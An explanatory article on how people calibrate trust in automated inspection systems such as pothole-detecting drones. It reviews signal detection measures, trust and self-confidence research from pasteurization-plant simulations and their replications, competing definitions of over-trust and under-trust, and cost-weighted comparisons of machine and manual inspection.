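# How people calibrate trust in automated inspection systems under changing conditions

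## What the operator of an automated inspection system decides

Automated inspection systems use cameras or other sensors and software to look for defects that people have traditionally looked for by eye, such as potholes in a road, cracks in a weld or damage to a power pole. A human operator usually remains responsible for the result and has to decide how far to rely on the machine. This is harder when light, weather or the inspected material changes, because the machine's performance can then change within hours. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for matching a person's trust in a machine to how well it actually works, and adjusting that trust whenever its performance changes.

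### The inspection task

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) used an online simulator in which a drone flies along a road, photographs the surface and reports potholes. As the drone approaches each checkpoint, a message prompts the operator to choose between relying on the drone's report and judging the photograph themselves. If the operator presses "Auto", the drone's software inspects the checkpoint, and its result appears for three seconds with a picture of the road. If the operator presses "Manual", only the picture appears, and the operator has to make the report.

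Operators in Okamura and Yamada's study didn't have time to check every picture of the road by eye, so they had to leave at least some checkpoints to the drone. Participants were asked to cover 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. By those estimates, inspecting every checkpoint manually would take 550 seconds, and an operator could inspect about 14 manually if the drone inspected the rest.

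Okamura and Yamada did not tell operators afterwards whether a report was right, because a real remote inspection system has only the image and its own result at the moment of inspection. To judge whether the drone is doing badly, an operator has to use the weather, the look of the pictures, results that seem wrong and, in this simulator, an on-screen reliability figure.

### Three ways to divide the work

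Not all inspection systems outside the laboratory give their operators this choice, because in some plans the machine inspects alone. Lithuania's state-owned road company, which maintains about 21,000 km of road, set out to replace its inspection vehicles with drones and have software search the footage for trouble spots, according to Global Construction Review's *Lithuania switches to drones for airborne pothole reconnaissance* (2022). If nobody also checks the footage, the only decision left to people is whether to use the system.

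More often, the machine examines every item and a person sees its finding before deciding. West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer* describes a trial in southern England in which dashboard cameras in eight inspection vehicles record the road, software identifies potholes, cracking and faded markings, and inspectors review and validate the findings.

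In the drone simulator, by contrast, the operator commits to either machine or manual inspection for each item before seeing what the machine has found. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, call a machine in this position a delegate, because the person lets it act "without reviewing its choice". This item-by-item choice is the main subject here. Much of the evidence on people and AI comes from settings where the machine advises, and that evidence does not automatically apply to delegation.

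One reason is that someone who receives advice can compare a particular answer with a particular image, which someone who delegates cannot do. In the model that Greenwood and colleagues propose, a person groups the cases that look alike to her, compares the machine's expected performance on that group with her own, and delegates if the machine's is better. For the drone operator, such a group might be "pictures taken in fog". She may know that the drone does poorly in fog without knowing which foggy pictures it will get wrong.

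Whether people favour their own judgement or the AI's may also depend on whether they have already formed a view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of faked videos. People mostly kept their own answers when the AI contradicted them. They switched in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The same people might still press "Auto" often, because a drone operator deciding whether to press it has not yet formed a view to defend, and pressing it saves the trouble of forming one.

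The division of work can affect accuracy even when the people and the software stay the same. Berger and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been about 4.5 percentage points higher if the person and the AI had judged each case independently, with a second person breaking ties, than when the person received the AI's advice.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) also gave people more options than the drone simulator does. They could delegate fully to an AI system, use it but verify its work, or reject its help. Over 392 trials, they chose to verify in 58.7%, rejected the AI in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. The drone simulator has no option to verify, so many people who would choose it have to press "Auto" or "Manual" instead, and a count of those presses cannot distinguish them from people with firm opinions about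 the drone.

Some evidence suggests that choosing well item by item is hard. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied classification tasks in which one partner could pass items to the other. Joint results improved when the AI decided which items to pass to people, but not when people decided which items to pass to the AI.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and sensitivity

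Judging the operator's choice requires a way to score an inspector, whether human or machine. Each inspection of an item has one of four outcomes. If the item has a defect, the inspector either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If the item is sound, the inspector either reports a defect anyway (a false alarm) or passes the item (a correct rejection). Road inspection software makes both kinds of error. According to *iWatchRoad* (2025), which describes a pothole detection system, potholes that are easy to see in daylight become almost invisible at night, which makes misses more likely. Models trained on too few images of undamaged road also tend to mistake shadows and utility covers for potholes, which causes false alarms.

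The hit rate is the share of defects that the inspector reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the inspector reports as defective. The base rate is the share of all items that have a defect.

If 30 of 100 photographs show a pothole, the base rate is 0.3. An inspector who answers "no defect" every time, without looking at the photographs, is right about 70 of them, which gives 70% accuracy without detecting any potholes. Accuracy therefore depends on the base rate as well as the ability to spot potholes.

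Signal detection theory, a body of methods for studying decisions under noise, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. Suppose that each picture leaves the inspector with an impression of how pothole-like it is, which one could write down as a number. Pictures of sound road give numbers scattered around a low average, pictures of potholes give numbers scattered around a higher one, and the two groups overlap. The inspector answers "pothole" whenever the number passes some threshold. How far apart the two averages lie, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime". Where the inspector puts the threshold is a separate matter. If both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ follows from the two rates:

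d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

A good inspector finds 27 of the 30 potholes and raises 7 false alarms on the 70 sound pictures. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, so d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. A poor inspector finds 15 of the 30 potholes and raises 28 false alarms. The rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so d′ = 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, which is close to guessing. The table also includes an inspector who never reports anything and a suspicious one who sees about as well as the good inspector but calls "pothole" on weaker evidence.

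| Inspector | Hits (of 30) | Misses | False alarms (of 70) | Correct rejections | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no defect" | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| Good | 27 | 3 | 7 | 63 | 90% | 2.56 |
| Suspicious | 29 | 1 | 14 | 56 | 85% | 2.68 |
| Poor | 15 | 15 | 28 | 42 | 57% | 0.25 |

(For the inspector who never reports a defect the formula breaks down, since z has no finite value at zero. The entry is 0 because someone who gives the same answer to every picture does not tell potholes from sound road at all.)

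The poor inspector is less accurate than the one who never looks, but has a slightly higher d′. The suspicious inspector is five points less accurate than the good one but no worse at seeing potholes. A road authority that worries more about missed potholes than wasted trips might well prefer the suspicious inspector.

This scoring needs both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but published figures often include only one of them. In a 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, the City of San José announced that cameras on city vehicles had identified potholes with 97% accuracy. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the same pilot, *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the 97% as a true positive rate, or hit rate, and gives no false-alarm rate for potholes. A system that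 reported a pothole in every picture would have a hit rate of 100%. The San José system is surely better than that, but its hit rate alone doesn't show how much better.

The base rate also affects how likely a report is to be true. With 30 potholes in 100 pictures, the good inspector makes 34 reports, 27 of them true. On a well-kept road with 10 potholes in 1,000 pictures, the same inspector, with the same d′ and threshold, would make 9 true reports and 99 false ones. Anyone checking those reports would find a pothole about once in twelve trips and might easily conclude that the inspector had got worse.

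### Average reliability and current reliability

A machine's hit and false-alarm rates change with the mix of inputs it receives. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response "for an input sampled from a given distribution". It recommends breaking accuracy down by type of case and comparing the test data with the environment where the system will work.

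Field reports rarely go into such detail. The University of Cincinnati's *Honda has invented an AI heads-up about potholes and road hazards* (2026) reports that test vehicles in a pilot project by Honda and Ohio's transport authorities monitored about 3,000 miles of road in varied weather and at different times of day. Accuracy for potholes was 89%, which Peak of Ohio's *Honda, DriveOhio complete pilot using vehicle data to detect roadway problems* describes as an average. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system but much less useful to someone looking at a wet road at night, because a system could average 89% by being equally good everywhere or by being excellent in sunshine and very poor in rain.

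A detector's accuracy can vary greatly between conditions. Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, trained four detectors on clear pictures of potholes and speed bumps, then tested them on copies they had artificially darkened or covered with rain or dust haze. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false reports. The most robust detector scored 0.88 on clear pictures, 0.86 at simulated dusk, 0.61 at night and 0.32 in severe darkness. Light rain lowered the detectors' scores only slightly, but heavy rain reduced all four to between 24% and 31% of their clear-weather scores.

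These conditions were simulated, and mean average precision is not the probability of getting a given picture right, so the scores cannot be applied directly to the drone operator's choice. Still, dusk hardly lowered the scores, while night lowered them a great deal, so an operator who had seen the software work well in fading light would have had little warning of the drop at night. Brightening the pictures does not always help. When Eje and colleagues applied a standard brightening program to the dusk pictures, scores fell by 16% to 31%.

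The operator therefore needs to know the machine's current reliability, which is the probability that it will inspect an item correctly under current conditions. Okamura and Yamada call this P_auto, and they call the operator's own probability of judging the item correctly by eye P_man. In their simulator, P_auto is 90% in good weather, with a d′ of 1.8, and 50% in bad weather, with a d′ of 0.1. The simulated drone is therefore less accurate in bad weather than an inspector who always answers "no pothole". (The good-weather figures do not quite fit the formula above, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 84% for a d′ of 1.8 at their base rate of 0.3. A correction that researchers often apply to small numbers of items lowers d′ and may explain the gap.)

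Suppose that four out of five checkpoints come up in good weather. The drone's average reliability is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Suppose too that the operator is right 75% of the time by eye, the figure Okamura and Yamada gave their participants, and that bad weather does not change this. That last assumption needs its own evidence. An operator who compared only the averages would always press "Auto" and get 82 of 100 checkpoints right. An operator who pressed "Auto" in good weather and "Manual" in bad would get 87 right. The difference comes from the 20 checkpoints in bad weather, where the drone gets 10 right and the operator gets 15.

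## Trust, self-confidence and the choice to rely on the machine

An operator who switches from "Auto" to "Manual" when the weather turns must have some idea of how well the drone is doing and how well they would do by eye. Researchers call the first judgment trust and the second self-confidence. Since the late 1980s, they have studied how far the two explain people's decisions to hand a task to a machine or do it themselves.

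### Attitude and behaviour

Writers have used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to depend on someone, or the act of depending on them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition most later studies use, defines it as an attitude. Someone who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as pressing "Auto".

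Lee and See took this distinction from a social psychology framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A drone operator might believe the drone misses potholes in fog, have a low opinion of it in those conditions, plan to inspect every foggy checkpoint by eye, and still press "Auto" because time is running out.

In Okamura and Yamada's simulator, people have to rely on the drone even if they don't trust it, because the time limit allows only about 14 manual inspections. To finish the route, they have to press "Auto" at the other eight checkpoints. A count of button presses would therefore show eight acts of reliance even for someone with no trust in the drone.

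People can also trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic mode and mean to use it, but don't because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Using a machine and checking it are separate decisions too. In a simulated airport security task, Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Participants' trust in the screener and their feelings towards it influenced both whether they used it and whether they monitored it for errors. A person who trusts the machine might still check its results because missing a gun would be so serious.

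Experiments usually measure trust through people's ratings and reliance through their behavior. Treating the two as distinct makes it possible to ask whether one leads to the other.

### The pasteurization plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and describes how it works. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible and can either type in the pump's flow rate or let an automatic controller set it.

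Like the drone operator, the dairy plant's operator chooses whether to hand over a function rather than receiving advice about it, although running a dairy is not inspection. An important difference is that the plant's operator can watch the vats and a running score, and so finds out fairly soon whether the automatic controller is doing well, while the drone operator never learns whether a report was right.

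Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used the plant for two experiments on what makes people trust a machine. In the one that Jieun Lee later repeated, six male engineering students worked with a pump that responded to commands exactly, with a constant error or with random errors. The flow-rate display could also be right, wrong by a constant amount or randomly wrong, which made nine combinations. In Lee's version, the constant error was 10%, and the random errors in the pump's behaviour had a standard deviation of 2%. The students rated the pump on a questionnaire as they worked.

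Trust depended mainly on how competent the students thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. For example, an operator who notices that a pump always runs 10% fast can compensate by setting it lower, but the students still trusted such pumps less. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. If the same holds for inspection, an operator who notices the drone's software missing potholes may start to doubt its reports of cracks, but not the drone's ability to fly.

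Muir and Moray also found a high positive correlation between trust and use. Students used automation they trusted and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. This study is the best-known evidence that trust leads people to hand over a task, but according to Jieun Lee, its six students had the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time.

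### Does trust begin with faith?

Muir and Moray also asked whether people base their trust on different things as they gain experience. They separated predictability (the machine acts consistently), dependability (one can count on it) and faith (it will cope with new situations). Muir had expected trust to depend first on predictability and eventually on faith, as psychologists had proposed for close relationships between people. Instead, faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability.

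This would matter for inspection, since a new operator who trusts a drone on faith has no evidence yet of how it performs in the rain. However, replications have not reproduced the order. In Jieun Lee's first replication, with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor at all four measurement points. In her second, with six female and six male engineering undergraduates, dependability came first at three of the four points and faith came first at the other, after the last training session. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, also failed to reproduce the original order and found that dependability came first. Their work overlaps with Lee's second replication, so the two are not independent. In FORRT's public atlas of replications, the entry for the original study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt, with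 the outcome "failed".

I would not put much weight on dependability either.

The questionnaire asked how far participants could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trusted it. Both teams also used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time according to how much each improves the fit. Lee had to drop participants whose plants crashed, which left nine people in one replication and ten in the other. With samples this small, including the original six participants, and with correlated predictors, small chance differences in the data can decide which predictor enters first.

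Other findings replicated only slightly better. In both of Lee's replications, random errors in the pump's display lowered overall trust, but errors in what the pump did had no reliable effect. Participants may have missed some of the errors. In the first replication, nine of the 12 participants knew that something was wrong but could not tell errors in the display from errors in the pump. Lee also set a default flow rate of 20 litres per second, whereas the original plant may have run at 80, which would have made its errors easier to see.

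The link between trust and use was also weaker. Overall trust correlated with time on automatic at 0.31 in the first replication and at 0.09 in the second, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Adding self-confidence

Whether it makes sense to rely on the machine depends on both the operator's trust in it and their confidence in their own ability to do the task. Suppose two operators both think the drone gets 80% of pictures right. One expects to get 70% right by eye and the other 90%. They trust the drone equally, but it makes sense only for the first operator to press "Auto".

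John Lee tested this idea in four experiments for his doctorate, which Moray supervised, and reported them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Lee and Moray also published papers on the subject in 1992 and 1994. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their version of the plant, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. Lee had operators rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and compared the ratings with what the operators did.

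In the second experiment, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between automatic and manual control. Lee fitted a time-series model, which allows for the influence of earlier runs on later ones. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control, and a third experiment gave similar results with different faults. Those are high figures for human behaviour, but the model also included each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control, so the percentages don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves.

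Later researchers drew a simple rule from this work:

rely on the machine if trust > self-confidence; otherwise do the task manually

In the drone operator's case, trust is the operator's estimate of the chance that the drone will get the picture right (P_trust), and self-confidence is the operator's estimate of their own chance (P̂_man). The rule describes what people do, and later formulas for over-trust and under-trust build on it. It leads to the better choice only if the two estimates rank the machine and the person correctly. In Okamura and Yamada's bad-weather condition, an operator who is right 75% of the time but still believes that the drone is right 80% of the time will follow the rule and press "Auto", even though the drone is right only half the time.

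### How well the rule predicts behaviour

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators followed the rule in only one direction. They took over when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. The others carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their reluctance. Lee and Moray concluded that operators had a bias towards persisting with manual control.

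Studies differ on whether people turn to automation when they struggle with manual control. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, summarise the pasteurization research as showing that participants turned to automation once they could not manage manually. The kind of fault may explain the difference, but an inspection manager would be unwise to assume that struggling inspectors will hand over to the machine without prompting.

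Jieun Lee's second replication tests the rule more directly, because she asked participants to rate both their trust and their self-confidence. Ten participants each worked in nine conditions, giving 90 cases. In the 33 cases where trust in the pump exceeded self-confidence in operating it, participants had the pump on automatic 31% of the time. In the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher, the figure was 25%. The difference is in the direction the rule predicts, but it is small. Someone who followed the rule strictly would have used automatic control all the time in the 33 cases and never in the 49. Participants said they preferred automatic control in only 12 of the 33 cases.

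*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested the rule on a task much closer to inspection. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality controllers. They saw each product as a vertical bar and decided whether to pass it or sort it out. The bar lengths came from one bell curve for intact products and another for faulty ones, and half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and the points served as lottery tickets.

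The students first did the task alone, then with an aid that showed a green bar for "pass" or a red one for "sort out" one second after the picture appeared. Half of them had an aid that was better than they were (90% of its cues were correct), and half had one that was worse (70%). Everyone trained with feedback on whether their decisions were right, but only half of each group kept getting it during the 200 trials that followed. The table gives sensitivity (d′) for the aids, the students alone and the two together.

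| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone (average of all 80) | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the student | 2.6 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Worse than the student | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

With the better aid and no feedback, students did not do significantly better than they had alone, and they would have done much better by copying all of the aid's answers. With feedback, they did almost as well as the aid. With the worse aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference.

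The ratings don't fit the rule very well. On five-point scales, the students' average confidence in their own decisions was 3.48. After training, average trust was 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the worse one. By the rule, students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but its cues still influenced their decisions. Students who started with more trust relied more on the green cues (a correlation of 0.31), whereas self-confidence had no detectable relationship with how much students used the aid. Feedback made students follow the better aid more without raising their trust ratings.

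These results are evidence against the rule as a general account of how people use automation, but weaker evidence against it as an account of delegation. The students always saw both the picture and the cue, so they could combine the two instead of choosing between them. Giving some weight to a weaker aid can even be sensible if its mistakes are unrelated to one's own. A drone operator who has to press one button or the other might follow the rule more closely. Tiredness may also explain some of the drop with the worse aid, because everyone worked alone first.

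### What else affects the choice

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students in their experiment were trying to work as a team with the aid. People may feel obliged to make some use of an assistant they are given, even a poor one, and to contribute to a task they are responsible for, even when the assistant is good. Wiczorek and Meyer cite research on advice between people in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice. The experiment did not test this explanation. Unlike a comparison of trust with self-confidence, though, the explanation would account for both too little use of the good aid and too much use of the bad one.

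The review *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three ways to choose badly: misjudging how well each option would work, failing to notice that there is a choice, and knowingly picking the worse option. The rule covers only misjudgement. In the drone simulator, a prompt at every checkpoint makes the choice hard to overlook, but an inspector whose software runs all day may get no such reminder.

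Habit seems to matter a great deal. In Jieun Lee's first replication, three of the nine people whose data she analysed ran the pump only by hand and three only on automatic through all nine combinations of faults, despite any changes in their trust and self-confidence. John Lee found that the individual biases in his model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so their apparent judgements about a particular machine may partly reflect their opinions about machines in general.

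Effort and workload can also affect trust and reliance. In the drone simulator, a manual inspection takes longer and requires the operator to make a judgement, so some presses of "Auto" may only show that a person wants a rest. In an experiment by Pearson (2016), 126 participants chose the safest route for a military convoy after an automated tool and a person had given them conflicting advice, and their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. A hurried inspector could therefore use the machine more while trusting it less. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences on the use of automation, and warn that these interact and that people differ so much that use is hard to predict.

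Accountability is harder to study in a laboratory, where participants don't have to answer for their mistakes. An inspector who signs the report may want to see the picture even if they believe the software reads it better, because they will have to explain any pothole it missed. Neither the pasteurization experiments nor Wiczorek and Meyer's varied who would be blamed for a mistake, but Wiczorek and Meyer cite an earlier finding that people did more of a shared task by hand as the risk increased.

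People at work can also rely on a machine in part, which the rule does not allow for. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres, where software sets the routes for trains. The signallers rarely turn it off. When they doubt what it will do next, they set a route themselves before the software can, or disable it on one stretch of track. Their activity differed clearly from person to person even when conditions at the workstations were very similar. Understanding of the automation stood out most among the aspects of trust that Balfe and colleagues measured, ahead of reliability and competence, which dominate laboratory results. Safety rules already require such software to be highly reliable, and it gives no advance sign of the route it will choose, so a signaller who understands how it works has a much better idea of when to step in.

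## What counts as too much or too little trust

An operator who compares their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves can still choose wrongly between the two, because either estimate may be wrong. Researchers call the resulting errors over-trust and under-trust, but they define these terms in two ways, so an operator can over-trust the machine by one definition and not by the other.

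### Comparing trust with reliability

The simple definition compares the operator's estimate of the machine's chance of success with the actual chance:

over-trust: P_trust > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_auto

An operator who thinks the drone gets 80% of pictures right in a storm, when it gets only 50% right, over-trusts it by 30 percentage points. Since nobody's estimate is exactly right, a practical measure needs to allow for small errors. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test system for measuring trust while people use an AI system, counts a gap as over-trust or under-trust only if it exceeds a threshold. Designers can set the threshold lower for riskier work.

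Whether an operator trusts a machine too much or too little also depends on how one measures the machine's performance. For example, a drone might find 29 of 30 potholes but raise 14 false alarms on 70 pictures of sound road. Its accuracy is 85%, its hit rate is 97%, and 67% of its pothole reports are true. An operator who rates it at 85% is perfectly calibrated judged by accuracy, but under-trusts it judged by hit rate and over-trusts it judged by the share of true reports. Okamura and Yamada's P_auto is the accuracy.

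In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each case, participants rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Their trust ratings came closest to the system's accuracy on the cases they had seen, but Ventura and colleagues thought the match might be a coincidence. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, which gives some support to treating trust as an estimate of the chance of success, although using similar sliders for all three may have made them more alike.

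An operator's trust in a drone is harder to measure at work than in a survey. Asking for a rating at every checkpoint would interrupt the inspection, and a questionnaire at the end may not reflect how much the operator trusted the drone an hour earlier.

### Comparing the machine with the operator

To avoid having to measure P_trust, Okamura and Yamada bring in the operator's own ability:

over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

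under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

In each line, the left inequality describes what the operator believes, and the right one describes what is true. Operators over-trust the machine if they think it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. They under-trust it if they think it is worse than they are when it is actually better.

An observer can detect this without questioning the operator. If people rely on the machine only when they trust it more than themselves, pressing "Auto" shows that P_trust is above P̂_man, and pressing "Manual" shows that it is below, so the observer doesn't need to know either number. The inequality on the right requires knowing only whether the person or the machine is currently more accurate. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating P_auto from the machine's sensors and algorithms, and P_man from the task and conditions or from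 trial inspections. In their drone experiments, the software applied this method to determine when to prompt people to reconsider.

Okamura and Yamada infer from a person's choice whether they trust the automation more than themselves, but people can choose for other reasons. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures and saw an automated detector's answer after giving their own. The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better, 81% chose their own answers. When students in one of the experiments explained their choices in writing, only 23% said they trusted themselves more than the detector. Some felt that it was fairer to earn a reward through their own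 work.

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) leave the hat off P̂_man and define over-trust as P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto. It follows that P_trust > P_auto, so anyone who over-trusts the machine by this formula also over-trusts it by the simple definition. But a button press can't show whether P_trust is above P_man, because people act on what they believe about their skill, which may be wrong. The version with the hat therefore fits the method better, and under it a person can over-trust the machine by the formula without over-trusting it by the simple definition.

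### Cases where the definitions disagree

Each of the five operators in this table relies on whichever they rate higher, the drone or themselves. The numbers are invented.

| Operator | P_auto | P_trust | P_man | P̂_man | Choice | Simple definition | Choice-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the drone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Manual (right) | Over-trust | Neither |
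| Underrates own skill | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Auto (wrong) | Neither | Over-trust |
| Overrates own skill | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Manual (wrong) | Neither | Under-trust |
| Overrates both | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Manual (wrong) | Over-trust | Under-trust |
| Underrates both | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Auto (right) | Under-trust | Neither |

The operator who overrates the drone is wrong by 20 points, but this does no harm because she still rates it below herself. The operator who underrates his own skill makes the worse choice even though he knows exactly how good the drone is. He needs to hear that he is good at spotting potholes, since a warning that the drone is unreliable would tell him nothing new.

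The definitions give opposite answers for an operator who overrates both the system and their own ability. This combination is plausible. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew their automated detector was imperfect still expected it to be right about 93% of the time. The researchers also cite extensive social psychology research showing that people overestimate their own abilities.

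The operator who underrates both the system and her own skill makes the right choice by luck, because her two mistakes cancel out. Correcting only one of them can make her choice worse. If a trainer raised only her estimate of her own skill, from 60% to the correct 75%, she would start pressing "Manual" and her accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%.

An operator can also meet both definitions by luck. Suppose he believes that the drone is right 90% of the time in all weather. On a sunny day, when the drone is in fact right 90% of the time, he is calibrated and makes the right choice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This operator's trust doesn't meet that standard, but nobody can tell until the weather changes.

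### Resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of reliability. If a drone's accuracy falls from 90% in good weather to 50% in a storm, but its operator's estimate falls only from 75% to 65%, her resolution is poor. If half the checkpoints are in good weather and half are in storms, her average estimate and the drone's average accuracy are both 70%. She looks perfectly calibrated on average, but her estimate is off by 15 percentage points at every checkpoint.

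Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. Someone with high functional specificity trusts the drone's pothole detection and its crack detection to different degrees if one works better than the other. Someone with high temporal specificity changes their trust as the machine's performance changes from moment to moment. With low temporal specificity, trust follows only long-term changes. An operator might gradually come to distrust the drone over a wet winter, but not lower their trust when a particular storm begins.

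Okamura and Yamada's method can't measure resolution, because a button press shows only whether trust is above or below self-confidence, not how much trust has changed. Suppose two operators both believe, correctly, that they are right 75% of the time. When a storm begins, one lowers her estimate of the drone's accuracy from 76% to 74%. She has hardly noticed the change, but she switches to "Manual" at the right moment. The other lowers his estimate from 95% to 78%. He has noticed much more of the change but still presses "Auto".

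*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) also cites work by Merritt and colleagues that separates how reliable people think a machine is from how much they trust it. Merritt and colleagues measure how accurate people's perception of reliability is, and how much perception and trust each change when reliability changes. If a drone starts doing worse, an operator's trust might stay the same because she hasn't noticed, or because she has noticed but doesn't trust it any less. A clearer display of reliability would give her new information only if she hadn't noticed.

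### When accuracy isn't everything

Both definitions assume that the operator cares only about getting pictures right. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may also rely on a machine to save time, reduce their workload or lower their risk. To allow for this, they suggest multiplying manual capability by a weight, γ:

P′_man = γ × P_man

A γ below 1 means the operator has a reason to avoid manual inspection, such as another task that needs attention, and a γ above 1 means she has a reason to prefer it. For example, if γ is 1, an operator who is right 75% of the time over-trusts a 70% accurate drone when she lets it do the inspection. If γ is 0.9, her weighted capability is 67.5%, which is below the drone's accuracy, so pressing "Auto" no longer counts as over-trust.

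Okamura and Yamada propose finding γ through experiments that vary the influences on people's choices, such as by giving participants a second task. This could easily become circular, because giving a low γ to everyone who often pressed "Auto" would excuse the behaviour researchers wanted to detect. Multiplying capability by γ also means the result is no longer a probability, since a γ of 1.4 would turn a capability of 75% into 105%.

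Okamura's dissertation offers a more general solution, which replaces the two probabilities with expected utilities. The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

EU(machine) = P_auto × U(machine succeeds) + (1 − P_auto) × U(machine fails)

EU(manual) = P_man × U(person succeeds) + (1 − P_man) × U(person fails)

Over-trust then requires EU(manual) > EU(machine) instead of P_man > P_auto. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, this is the same as the original definition. In Okamura's driving examples, someone who enjoys driving gets more value from doing it manually, even if the car drives better. Where traffic rules forbid automated driving, its value drops to zero. A driver who wants to text has a third option, texting while the car drives, and the value of that option depends on whether both tasks succeed.

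An analysis of road inspection needs to distinguish between kinds of failure, because a missed pothole can damage a car or injure a cyclist, while a false alarm only wastes a trip. The general form of Okamura's formula allows any number of outcomes. Suppose the operator and the drone each inspect the same 100 pictures, 30 of which show a pothole. A miss costs 500, a false alarm costs 20, and the extra time for manual inspection costs 1 per picture.

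| | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Cost of extra time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By eye | 90 | 3 | 7 | 1,500 | 140 | 100 | 1,740 |
| Drone | 85 | 1 | 14 | 500 | 280 | 0 | 780 |

The operator is more accurate, but leaving the pictures to the drone costs less than half as much, mainly because the drone misses fewer potholes. If a miss cost only 20, the same as a false alarm, the drone's mistakes would cost 300 and the operator's 200. The drone would still be cheaper overall if the operator's extra time cost more than 1 per picture.

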